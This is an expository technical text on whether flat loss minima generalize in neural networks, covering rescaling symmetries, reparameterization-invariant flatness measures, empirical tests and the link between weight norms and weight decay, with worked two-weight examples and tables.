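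Pouplin and colleagues propose to measure flatness by the scalar curvature of the loss surface, which at a minimum equals

(tr H)² − tr(H²).

They argue that a smaller scalar curvature means the loss is more robust to changes in the weights. The two-weight network is a counterexample. Its Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue at each minimum, so the scalar curvature is 0 at all of them, but the loss rises about fifty times as steeply near (0.1, 10) as near (1, 1).

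### What the result refutes

Two networks that compute the same function make the same predictions on new data, so they generalize equally well. But their raw flatness, which is flatness without any correction for rescaling, can differ by any factor. Raw flatness is therefore not a property of the function and cannot by itself make a function generalize.

The theorems are compatible with a correlation between flatness and generalization among the minima that training reaches. Training may rarely end at settings as lopsided as a = 0.1, w = 10. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima found by standard methods, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. Any inference from a flat minimum to the network's function relies on that correlation, which has to be tested.

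The narrower claim that the very flattest minima generalize also survives. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, prove a version of it for networks with one hidden layer and at least as many hidden units as training examples. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors whose dimension equals the number of examples, n, and the correct output depends on only a few directions of the input. They also describe minima that fit the training data perfectly but have hidden units pointing in the wrong directions and fail on new data. For ReLU, the Hessian trace of these minima is at least about √n times the smallest trace that any perfect fit can have, and no rescaling closes the gap. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of roughly 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

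They also prove that every minimum generalizes if its trace is within a constant factor of the smallest. The theorem requires that the labels contain little noise, that the network can closely approximate the true function, and that this function is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction.

Results on whether flat minima generalize depend on the data. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) studies convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks, and constructs cases where flat minima do badly on new data while sharp ones do as well as possible. In one case, a training method designed to find flat neighborhoods quickly reaches a flat minimum that still generalizes poorly. Vardhan and colleagues reply that this construction uses handcrafted losses and inputs made of zeros and ones, and that the coincidences it needs are unlikely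 with Gaussian inputs. Real images and text fit neither description, so neither result settles what to expect of large trained networks.

### Tests of raw sharpness on trained networks

Experimental results were mixed from early on. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. With plain training, this eigenvalue rose with batch size, as expected. But networks trained with regularization, which adds constraints against overfitting, tended to have larger eigenvalues and generalized better.

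*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) also reports a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization in its experiments. It cites a comparison of more than 40 measures, by Jiang and colleagues, in which sharpness measures were among the best predictors of generalization. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, mention the criticism that this comparison's protocol can hide cases where a measure fails.

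*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) questions whether the largest Hessian eigenvalue should count as a measure of generalization at all. It cites earlier work in which the correlation between the two disappeared when researchers trained with the Adam algorithm instead of stochastic gradient descent.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalization are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the least sharp networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness, with and without a correction for rescaling, and found no support for either hypothesis. They also note that raw curvature closely follows the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. A high learning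 rate improves generalization in some setups and harms it in others, so a correlation between raw sharpness and generalization may only reflect the learning rate.

The same researchers also trained 200 simple networks of the form f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + …, on data where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Under a simplifying assumption about the data, the Hessian trace at a minimum is the sum of all uᵢ² + vᵢ², so it changes when u grows and v shrinks in proportion. A trace corrected for this predicted the test loss better than the raw trace did. At least in this small case, ignoring the symmetry makes the trace a worse predictor even among networks that training actually produced.

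Recent results on larger networks are also mixed. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) finds an association between test performance and an upper bound on the largest Hessian eigenvalue across about 350 trained solutions. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) keeps the stage of training where the largest eigenvalue is lowest. This gave 55.4% accuracy on a related set of images, compared with 56.9% for another criterion based on the Hessian. In a second comparison, the accuracies were 56.4% and 56.8%, respectively.

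Whether flatter minima generalize better can also depend on how researchers obtain the minima they compare. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the region around each minimum where the training loss stays below a threshold. They used 500 random directions scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, which partly corrects for rescaling. Larger regions went with better test accuracy when they varied the batch size, but with worse test accuracy when they varied the amount of training data. For example, when they measured the loss on a small subset of MNIST, networks trained on only that subset had much larger regions than networks trained on more data, but generalized far worse.

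*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares training methods over ten runs. In each run, every method started from the same weights and used the same data order. One method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights at each step. The raw measure was the average change in loss at 100 points close to the final weights, divided by the radius that SAM uses. The averages below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap between the two.

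| Training method | Raw sharpness | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 72.0% |
| Weight decay | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 72.1% |
| SAM | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 79.4% |
| Weight decay and SAM | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 80.2% |
| Altered copies of the images | 0.19 | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Altered copies and SAM | 0.13 | 97.7% | 90.8% |

The flattest networks did worst on new images, and the two sharpest groups did best. The networks in the last two rows are probably so much sharper because they did not fit the training images perfectly. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the usual loss by making its scores larger, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that sharpness then falls toward zero along with the loss. A network that fits its training data completely can therefore look very flat because its loss is tiny. This explains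 the first four rows less easily, since all four methods reached 100% training accuracy and test accuracy still rose with sharpness, although sharpness differed only by a factor of about six. Rescaling is not the explanation either, since the plainly trained networks were also the flattest by two measures that rescaling does not affect.

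## Flatness measures that ignore rescaling

When one rescales a layer, its curvature falls by the same factor by which its squared weights grow, so the product of the two does not change. In the two-weight network, the curvature is H_aa = w² in the direction of a and H_ww = a² in the direction of w. If we multiply each curvature by the square of its own weight and add the results, we get

a²·H_aa + w²·H_ww = a²w² + w²a² = 2(aw)²,

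which is 2 wherever aw = 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 1 + 1. At (2, ½) it is 4 · ¼ + ¼ · 4, which is 2 again, although the uncorrected trace there is 4.25.

### Curvature times squared weights

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, apply this correction to whole layers. With w_l for the weights of layer l and H_l for the Hessian with respect to those weights alone, they compute

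‖w_l‖² · tr H_l

or the same product with the largest eigenvalue in place of the trace.

This accounts for one scaling factor per layer, but every ReLU unit can have its own factor. Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights 1 and 1 and outgoing weights ½ and ½, again trained on x = 1, y = 1. The curvature with respect to an incoming weight is the square of the matching outgoing weight, so the measure for the incoming layer is (1 + 1)(¼ + ¼) = 1. If we double the first unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight, the function stays the same, but the measure rises to (4 + 1)(1/16 + ¼), or about 1.56.

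For this case, Petzka and colleagues define a measure for each unit j,

w_jᵀ H_j w_j,

where w_j is the list of the unit's incoming weights. In the example it is ¼ for each unit, before and after the change. They prove that it survives any change that multiplies individual weights by positive numbers and preserves the function. The price is that w_jᵀ H_j w_j records the curvature in a single direction, the one in which all of the unit's incoming weights grow in proportion. The loss could rise steeply in every other direction without affecting it.

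A later version comes out of an argument about generalization. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, write the network as g(wφ(x)), where φ(x) is the list of m features that a layer receives from the layers below it and w is that layer's weight matrix. If one changes the features by a small matrix A, then

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ,

so changing the features has the same effect as changing the weights by wA. This weight change is automatically in proportion to the weights. Averaged over random rotations and reflections A of size δ, the loss at a minimum rises by about

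(δ²/2m) · κ, with κ = Σ (w_s · w_t) tr H_st,

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows s and t of the weight matrix and H_st holds the second derivatives for that pair. The number κ is the relative flatness (a large κ, confusingly, means a sharp minimum). It approximates the gap between test loss and training loss under two conditions. The training examples must represent the data well, and inputs whose features are close to those of a training example must have the same correct answer as that example.

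Layer rescaling does not change relative flatness, and neither does unit rescaling unless the rescaled units feed the layer being measured. In the example with two hidden units, κ for the incoming layer is (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)², which is always 1. For the outgoing layer it is (a₁² + a₂²)(φ₁² + φ₂²), which rises from 1 to 1.56 as before. To fix this, Petzka and colleagues divide each feature by its spread over the training examples and multiply the weights applied to it by the same number. Their theorem uses the variance as the spread, but only the standard deviation cancels the factor α, since the variance grows by α². Units whose output is constant on the training data have to be removed first, because their standard deviation is zero.

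For a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so every weight setting is equally flat when measured by the Hessian alone. Relative flatness κ then reduces to a constant times ‖w‖², the ridge regression penalty, and differs between weight settings only through the weight norm.

Adaptive sharpness corrects the search region instead. Kwon and colleagues introduced it in 2021 along with ASAM, a variant of the training method SAM. Where ε-sharpness looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance, adaptive sharpness measures each weight's step relative to the weight itself. It is the largest value of L(θ + ε) − L(θ) over all steps ε with

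(ε₁/θ₁)² + (ε₂/θ₂)² + … ≤ ρ².

In the two-weight network, such a step takes a to a(1 + s) and w to w(1 + t), with s² + t² ≤ ρ². Starting from a minimum, the loss becomes ½((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)², which doesn't depend on a or w. For ρ = 0.1 its maximum is about 0.011 at every minimum, whereas ε-sharpness rose from 0.011 at (1, 1) to 0.5 at (0.1, 10). A weight of exactly zero cannot move under this rule, however steeply the loss rises around it.

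Adaptive sharpness measures every weight against its own size, which makes it invariant to rescaling but not to rotations of the hidden units. These rotations leave the function unchanged when the hidden units are linear, as they effectively are between the value and output matrices of an attention head. For example, suppose the incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, 0). The sum of each squared weight times its curvature is then 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, all four weights are about 0.71 and the sum is 1, although the function is the same. The ordinary trace of the Hessian is 2 in both cases.

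| Measure | One factor per layer | One factor per hidden unit | Rotation between linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | changes | changes | same |
| Squared layer norm × layer trace | same | changes | same |
| Relative flatness | same | changes for units that feed the layer | same |
| Relative flatness with normalized features | same | same | changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | same | same | changes |
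| Rényi sharpness of a layer | same | changes | same |

### Comparing a layer's eigenvalues with one another

Rényi sharpness, the last row of the table, does without the size of the weights. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, start from the observation that rescaling a layer multiplies all eigenvalues of that layer's Hessian by the same number. Their shares of the total,

pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …),

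therefore stay as they were. The Rényi sharpness is

R = log(p₁^α + p₂^α + …) / (α − 1),

the negative of a quantity from information theory called Rényi entropy, with α any positive number except 1. It is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal. The intuition is that with even eigenvalues there is no particularly steep direction for a small change in the data to hit.

Rényi sharpness depends on the relative sizes of a layer's eigenvalues but not on their overall scale. A layer with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and a layer with eigenvalues 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 both get −log 3. In the two-weight network, each layer has one weight and therefore one eigenvalue, so the Rényi sharpness is zero at every minimum. It is debatable whether this is still flatness in the sense of how little the loss rises near a minimum.

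The choice of α can also change which of two layers is flatter. For example, a layer with one eigenvalue of 70 and ten of 3 has a sharpness of −1.89 at α = ½ and −0.90 at α = 1.5. A layer with three equal eigenvalues has a sharpness of −1.10 at both, so the first layer is flatter at α = ½ and sharper at α = 1.5. Zhang and colleagues recommend ½ if the eigenvalues that matter form widely separated groups and 1.5 if they form a single group.

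Their invariance proof covers layer rescaling with ReLU-like activation functions. For transformers with the common GELU activation it holds only approximately.

### Converting the metric along with the weights

The corrections so far deal with symmetry. Kristiadi and colleagues deal with changes of coordinates, and their repair, replacing H with E = G⁻¹H, already worked for the tripled units. The general proof is short. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones, so that a small step v becomes Jv. The length of a step and the loss increase along it cannot depend on the coordinates. At a minimum, G and H therefore convert by the same rule,

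G′ = J⁻ᵀ G J⁻¹ and H′ = J⁻ᵀ H J⁻¹.

The determinant of the Hessian alone, a popular flatness measure, changes to det H / (det J)². For E we get

E′ = (J⁻ᵀ G J⁻¹)⁻¹ J⁻ᵀ H J⁻¹ = J G⁻¹ Jᵀ J⁻ᵀ H J⁻¹ = J E J⁻¹,

and so

det E′ = det J · det E · (1/det J) = det E.

The trace and eigenvalues are also unchanged, because JEJ⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as E. The proof does not use the specific form of G.

Omitting the conversion can distort a comparison between models. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network and computed a score for Bayesian model comparison that contains the determinant of the Hessian. The score was −212.7. When they rewrote the same trained network with weight normalization and recomputed the score without the conversion, it was −227.1. The loss part of the score was −143.4 both times.

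For networks with a rescaling symmetry, though, the determinant is invariant but cannot distinguish between minima. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along every orbit of minima, so det E is 0 at every minimum of the two-weight network. The trace of E is not zero, but with the ordinary metric it changes along the orbit.

Describing the two-weight network in the coordinates ln a and ln w shows how to make the trace ignore rescaling. Rescaling adds a constant to one coordinate and subtracts it from the other, and this shift doesn't change the curvature. In these coordinates, all four entries of the Hessian are 1 at every minimum, so its trace is 2. The trace stays at 2 if we use the Euclidean metric on ln a and ln w, but it becomes a² + w² again if we convert the original Euclidean metric into the new coordinates, as Kristiadi and colleagues prescribe.

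Such a declaration is a choice of a new metric that measures a step by its size relative to the weight. In the original coordinates its entries are 1/a² and 1/w², and tr(G⁻¹H) is the sum a²·H_aa + w²·H_ww from the start of this section. Multiplying curvature by squared weights is therefore a special case of G⁻¹H. Rescaling doesn't change the trace because the metric gives a step the same length before and after rescaling. Under the ordinary metric the length changes. For example, if we multiply a by 10, a step of 0.1 in a becomes a step of 1.

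### The Fisher information as a metric

One candidate for G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights change slightly. Its entries are products of pairs of derivatives of the log-probability, averaged over inputs and over outputs drawn from the network's own predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses it to define sharpness as tr(G⁻¹H). The paper justifies this choice with a theorem by Čencov. By this theorem, the Fisher information is the only metric on a space of probability distributions that is invariant under sufficient statistics. These are summaries of the data that lose no information about the distribution.

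Čencov's theorem concerns distributions, however, and many weight settings can produce the same distribution. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that for this reason the Fisher matrix of an overparameterized network is singular. It gives length zero to some steps and has no inverse. In the two-weight network, if we read the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix for (a, w) is

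| | a | w |
|---|---|---|
| a | w² | aw |
| w | aw | a² |

with determinant w²a² − (aw)² = 0. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* assumes both that this matrix has an inverse and that the network has enough spare weights to reach zero training loss. The second assumption tends to rule out the first.

We can still invert the matrix in the directions where it isn't zero. But at every minimum of the two-weight network, where aw = 1, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian and the trace is 1. More generally, with squared loss and a perfect fit, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix on the training inputs, so the trace only counts the independent directions in which the weights affect the training outputs. Two perfect fits with the same count therefore have the same Fisher-based sharpness, even if they compute different functions.

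Practitioners usually avoid the inversion problem by damping, which means adding a small constant to the diagonal. With a damping constant of 1, the trace is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.81 at (2, ½), because damping adds the identity matrix, which is the ordinary metric and changes under rescaling. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* uses damping in its experiments, keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, and acknowledges that this estimator is only approximately invariant. Without damping, the diagonal version would be unaffected by rescaling, but it would equal w²/w² + a²/a² = 2 at every minimum of the two-weight network, which is again a count, this time of weights.

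### Curvature on the quotient space

Another approach is to remove the symmetry before measuring flatness. The quotient space does this by treating each orbit as a single point. In the two-weight network with both weights positive, the product k = aw identifies the orbit, so the quotient space is the set of positive numbers k, and the loss on it is ½(k − 1)². This removes the direction in which the loss did not change, along with the zero eigenvalue that made the determinant useless.

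Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on this space. For squared loss and a network that fits n training examples exactly, it equals

(‖∇f(x₁)‖² + … + ‖∇f(xₙ)‖²) / n,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient, on the quotient space, of the output for example i.

Lengths appear in this formula, so the quotient space needs a metric too. Miyagawa assumes a "fixed Riemannian metric" in the general theory and does not say which. A metric on the weights gives one on the quotient only if it respects the symmetry, and the ordinary metric does not. The shortest ordinary step from the orbit k = 1 to the orbit k = 1.01 is about 0.007 from (1, 1) but only 0.001 from (0.1, 10), so the distance between the two orbits would depend on the starting point.

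With such a metric, the trace of the Hessian on the quotient space equals the metric-corrected trace tr(G⁻¹H) on the weights, because the Hessian at a minimum is zero along the orbit and that direction contributes nothing to the trace. The quotient space therefore adds no new trace measure, but it does provide a determinant that can be nonzero and a distance between orbits.

Miyagawa does draw a consequence from it that raw flatness cannot have. If the quotient flatness is F, the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input, taken over the training examples, is at most

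Λ²C²F/ρ².

Here Λ is the largest factor by which the first weight matrix can stretch its input, ρ is the length of the shortest training input, and C is a constant that relates gradients on the quotient space to gradients in the first layer. A network with small slopes changes little near a training example. This bounds the test error if most test inputs lie close to a training example, the true function changes slowly, and the network is linear around each training example.

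The constant C depends on the metric. Doubling all lengths on the quotient space divides F by four and multiplies C² by four, which leaves the bound unchanged. The value of F therefore means little without C, although the bound is still meaningful.

The theory also excludes weights that any nontrivial symmetry leaves unchanged, such as those with two identical hidden units, which can be swapped without effect. Şimşek and colleagues found such duplicate units at the end of training. Miyagawa names permutations as an open problem because they give the quotient space singular points where the usual calculus fails.

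The orbits are much larger in transformers, because whole matrices can be inserted between the parts of an attention head. *Hide and Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) applies the quotient approach to transformers.

### Why invariance cannot choose the metric

Any metric gives a sharpness that doesn't depend on the coordinates, as long as the metric is converted when the coordinates change. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore argue that invariance should not be the deciding reason for using the Fisher matrix. Requiring invariance under rescaling as well rules out some metrics, but the choice among the rest can still change which of two functions is sharper.

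Take the network f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ with positive weights, and train it on the single example x = (1, 1), y = 1. It fits perfectly whenever k₁ = u₁v₁ and k₂ = u₂v₂ add up to 1. One solution is even, with k₁ = k₂ = ½. Another is lopsided, with k₁ = 0.9 and k₂ = 0.1. The two functions differ on other inputs. For any number p, we can define a metric whose entry is vᵢ²/kᵢ^p for uᵢ and uᵢ²/kᵢ^p for vᵢ. All of these metrics respect the rescaling of each pair, and the corrected trace works out to

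tr(G⁻¹H) = 2(k₁^p + k₂^p).

| p | Meaning of the metric or the trace | Even solution | Lopsided solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | metric is the diagonal of the Fisher matrix | 4 | 4 |
| ½ | no common name | 2.83 | 2.53 |
| 1 | trace equals the smallest ordinary trace on the orbit | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | metric measures steps relative to the weights | 1 | 1.64 |

The even solution is flatter when p = 2, the lopsided one is flatter when p = ½, and the two are equally flat when p = 0 or 1. All four measures are invariant to both changes of coordinates and rescaling, so a claim that training favors the flatter function has to specify a metric and justify it on grounds beyond invariance.

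One possible reason is the training method. Kristiadi and colleagues observe that plain gradient descent implies the ordinary metric, while the Adam algorithm implies one built from its running average of squared gradients. When they took the metric into account, they found that Adam reached much sharper minima than stochastic gradient descent. This result doesn't depend on coordinates, but it does depend on the metric, which differs between the two algorithms. Choosing the metric by training method also brings back the original problem, because the ordinary metric is not invariant under rescaling.

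Another possible reason is success. If one corrected measure reliably predicted which networks generalize, that would be a good argument for its metric.

### How well corrected measures predict generalization

In 2019, Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with four ways of drawing the starting weights and four batch sizes from 4 to 512, nine times each. For the last hidden layer, the product of squared norm and Hessian trace had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between test and training loss. Replacing the trace with the largest eigenvalue gave a somewhat lower correlation. They then rescaled the layers of all the trained networks by random factors between 5 and 25. The measures without the norm factor lost most of their correlation, and those with it were unaffected. This rescaling result only confirms what the formulas guarantee. The original correlations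 are real evidence, but they come from one small architecture, and much of the variation came from the batch size and the learning rate that went with it.

In the follow-up, Petzka and colleagues compared measures on 110 LeNet5 minima from different starting weights, learning rates, batch sizes and training algorithms. Relative flatness correlated with the generalization gap more strongly than the Hessian trace, the sum of squared weights and a flatness measure that had done best in an earlier large comparison. The Fisher–Rao norm, the only other measure unaffected by rescaling, correlated worst, so invariance to rescaling alone does not make a measure predictive.

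They also tested their condition that nearby inputs share the same correct answer. They generated artificial data from four clusters, two for each of two classes, and drew 100 data sets of 500 examples at each of several distances between the classes. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap when the classes were farther apart, and the correlation vanished when nearby points often had different labels. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also limits the measure to data where nearby points usually share a label.

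This theory's bound is weak in practice. It contains the factor n^(−2/(4+m)) for n training examples and m features. With 50,000 examples and 84 features, the factor is about 0.78, so collecting more data hardly improves the guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi sharpness on ResNets and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, training algorithm and strength of weight decay. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs, to measure how consistently the sharper network had the larger generalization gap. Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the gap than the Hessian trace, the Fisher–Rao norm, and the sharpness measures behind SAM and ASAM did.

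However, they tried several values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which favors their measure, although they also searched over 13 values of ρ for the SAM and ASAM measures. Their rule for choosing α from the eigenvalues agreed with the best value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. This makes the selection less arbitrary, but they formed the rule on the same kind of networks. A fair test would first fix α by the rule, then measure the correlation on new networks.

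They also used Rényi sharpness as a penalty during training. A ResNet-50 trained this way on TinyImageNet reached 63.3% test accuracy, compared with 62.6% for ASAM, 60.7% for SAM and 59.6% for plain training. The lead over ASAM was at most about half a percentage point for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.8 points for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. To save computation, they replaced the Hessian with squared gradients and treated all layers as one, although the invariance holds only layer by layer. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence about Rényi sharpness itself.

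There is less evidence for Fisher-based and quotient measures. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* reports that its sharpness measure tracks generalization better than the ordinary trace in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its theoretical support is flawed. The paper concludes from its generalization bound that flatter minima generalize better, but the printed bound has sharpness in the denominator, so it falls as sharpness rises.

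Miyagawa trained 32 networks with 6 to 40 hidden units on 25 examples. All 28 networks that fit the data satisfied the bound on test error. Every test input was within a distance of 0.15 of a training input, so the condition that test data lie near training data held by design. A bound can hold for every network without ranking any two of them correctly. Miyagawa calls the empirical evidence limited and says the link between flatness and generalization is difficult to reproduce in deep networks.

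The broader tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues weigh against these results. They covered 12 definitions of sharpness, including corrected ones, and supported neither the strong nor the weak hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that the ASAM measure showed little or no correlation with generalization in that study's larger experiments. However, the corrected trace did better than the raw trace in the study's simple networks with sparse true coefficients.

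Correcting flatness measures for rescaling removes a source of error, and in small controlled settings it can turn a poor predictor of generalization into a good one. For large networks, no corrected measure has predicted generalization well enough across independent tests to justify its particular choice of metric.

### When a shortcut brings the symmetry back

A correlation also doesn't show whether flatness causes generalization. To test this, researchers have penalized flatness or sharpness during training. Exact relative flatness often takes too much compute for this, so some of them used the proxy that Opazo examined in September 2026.

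For a classifier's last layer and one example, exact relative flatness has a simple form. Let h be the list of features that reaches the layer, let W have one row of weights per class, and let p_c be the predicted probability of class c. Then

κ = ‖h‖² · (variance of the rows of W, weighted by the probabilities p_c).

Adding the same vector to every row does not change a variance, so κ ignores the shift that leaves all predictions alone. The proxy replaces the variance with an upper bound,

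‖h‖² · ‖W‖² · (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …),

and the squared norm ‖W‖² does change with the shift.

With two classes, a single feature h = 1, and rows 0 and ln 2, the probabilities are ⅓ and ⅔, κ is 0.107, and the proxy is 0.214. Adding 10 to both rows leaves the probabilities and κ unchanged but raises the proxy to about 95. Opazo's repair, which subtracts the average row first, gives 0.107 in both cases. The repaired proxy is the raw proxy's minimum over all shifts. With more than two classes, it is usually still larger than κ.

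There was a second error, in using the proxy to certify robustness, which the same tiny classifier illustrates. If the training data are three copies of the input x = 1, two labeled as the second class and one as the first, the weights above minimize the average loss. When Opazo moved one input from 1 to 0.99, the loss on that example rose by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the published certificate allowed. The certificate included only the curvature of the loss, not its slope, but at a minimum of the average loss the slopes for individual examples can cancel without being zero.

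The slope term that the certificate drops also matters in real networks. When Opazo changed the features of 2,048 test images by 0.1% of their length in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, this term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term that the certificate keeps. A corrected bound that includes the slope and replaces ‖W‖² with the largest distance between two rows of W held in all 71,680 measurements.

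As a training penalty, the raw proxy pushes equivalent classifiers toward different functions. Opazo proves this for a single example with fixed features and also shows that, with three or more classes, changing the penalty's strength almost never corrects this. In each of 45 paired tests, Opazo took one training step from each of two weight settings that gave the same predictions. The predictions no longer matched after the step when the raw proxy was used with large shifts, but they still matched with the repaired proxy.

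The penalty experiments that prompted this work tested whether flatness plays a causal role in the delay seen in grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later generalizes. In long CIFAR-10 runs, Opazo found that the penalty substantially but reversibly suppressed generalization. The evidence that it specifically delays generalization after memorization was less consistent.

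## Weight norms before and after removing the rescaling

In the two-weight network, the squared norm a² + w² equals the Hessian trace at every minimum. Rescaling from a = w = 1 to a = 0.1, w = 10 therefore raises both from 2 to 100.01 without changing the function, so the function does not determine the squared norm.

The repair is shorter than it was for flatness. Since (|a| − |w|)² cannot be negative,

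a² + w² ≥ 2|aw|,

which is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The two sides are equal exactly when |a| = |w|. Rescaling keeps aw fixed, so the smallest squared norm on an orbit is 2|aw|. For aw = 1 that is 2, and the network reaches it at (1, 1). "The smallest norm that computes this function" is thus well defined, although "the norm of this function" is not. Dong and Cheng argue for the same step in general, assigning complexity to a class of equivalent weight settings and not to one member of it.

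In a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(wᵢ·x + bᵢ, 0),

every unit has its own factor α, and the inequality applies to each unit separately:

α²‖wᵢ‖² + aᵢ²/α² ≥ 2|aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖.

Half the smallest sum of squares on the orbit is therefore Σ|aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖. (The literature usually includes the half, and the sum leaves out the biases bᵢ.)

This number is defined for each orbit, and one function can have several orbits. Two units with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weights 3 and −2 compute max(x, 0) and give the value 5, while a single unit that computes the same function gives 1. To get one number per function, one has to minimize over all weight settings that compute it, with any number of hidden units.

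### What the smallest norm measures in a function

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out this minimum for functions of one input. With one hidden layer, as many units as needed and no penalty on the biases, the cost of f is

R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change of slope. For a piecewise linear function, it is the sum of the slope changes at the kinks. The other term adds the slopes at the far left and the far right.

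Rescaling every unit until its incoming weight is 1 or −1 turns the cost into Σ|aᵢ| and shows where both terms come from. Each unit is flat on one side of its threshold and sloped on the other, so it contributes one kink of size |aᵢ|. The cost is therefore at least the total size of the function's kinks. The units that slope to the right of their threshold set the slope at the far right, and the others set the slope at the far left, so the sum of these two slopes cannot exceed Σ|aᵢ| either. By the theorem, the actual cost equals the larger of these two lower bounds.

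The function max(x, 0) has norm 1, and |x| has norm 2. The straight line f(x) = x has no kink but also has norm 2, because the network has to build it as max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0). A zigzag whose slope flips ten times between 1 and −1 has norm 20. So a low norm means that the slope changes little in total, however many pieces the function has. The norm also depends on the units of the input, since stretching the x-axis by a factor of two halves it.

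Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighboring data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes at the two ends, fits the data with the smallest possible weight norm. Other fits can have the same norm. For example, where the slope only rises, it may rise gradually or in one jump. They trained networks with 20 and with 100 hidden units on the same ten points, and both reached the smallest possible norm, 4.35, with different functions. So even if training always minimized the norm, that need not determine which function it finds.

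### The pull of weight decay

Many invariant quantities have no connection to training, but the smallest norm has one through weight decay. Savarese and colleagues show that minimizing

loss + λ · ½(sum of squared weights)

over the weights amounts to minimizing loss + λ·R(f) over functions, provided the network has at least one more hidden unit than there are training examples. The penalty refers to weights, but at its global minimum it acts as a penalty on the function.

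The two-weight network shows how training gets there. Under gradient descent with very small steps, and with g = aw − 1,

da/dt = −wg − λa and dw/dt = −ag − λw.

If we multiply the first equation by 2a and the second by 2w and subtract, the terms with g cancel:

d(a² − w²)/dt = −2λ(a² − w²).

With weight decay (λ > 0), the imbalance between the weights decays exponentially, and training moves toward |a| = |w|, the smallest-norm point of the orbit. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the imbalance keeps its initial value.

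Weight decay can take a long time to balance the weights. The imbalance halves in a training time of about 0.35/λ, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 35,000 steps. A network can therefore fit its data long before its weights are balanced, and its norm is then larger than its function requires.

Because the trace and the squared norm coincide in the two-weight network, the smallest-norm point is also the flattest point of the orbit. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) shows that on toy examples the same rescaling minimizes the norm, the gradient and the Hessian trace. This no longer holds in larger networks, so weight decay need not lead to the flattest point of an orbit.

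### The same function at another price

The smallest norm still depends on the architecture. Take the linear function f(x) = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ and store each coefficient as a single weight, as a product of two weights, or as a product of three. For three factors the inequality of means reads

u² + v² + s² ≥ 3|uvs|^(2/3).

The table gives the smallest sum of squares for the even function (k₁ = k₂ = ½) and the lopsided one (0.9 and 0.1) from the previous section. Both functions fit the training example x = (1, 1), y = 1.

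| Weights per coefficient | Smallest sum of squares | Even function | Lopsided function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k₁² + k₂² | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2(\|k₁\| + \|k₂\|) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3(\|k₁\|^(2/3) + \|k₂\|^(2/3)) | 3.78 | 3.44 |

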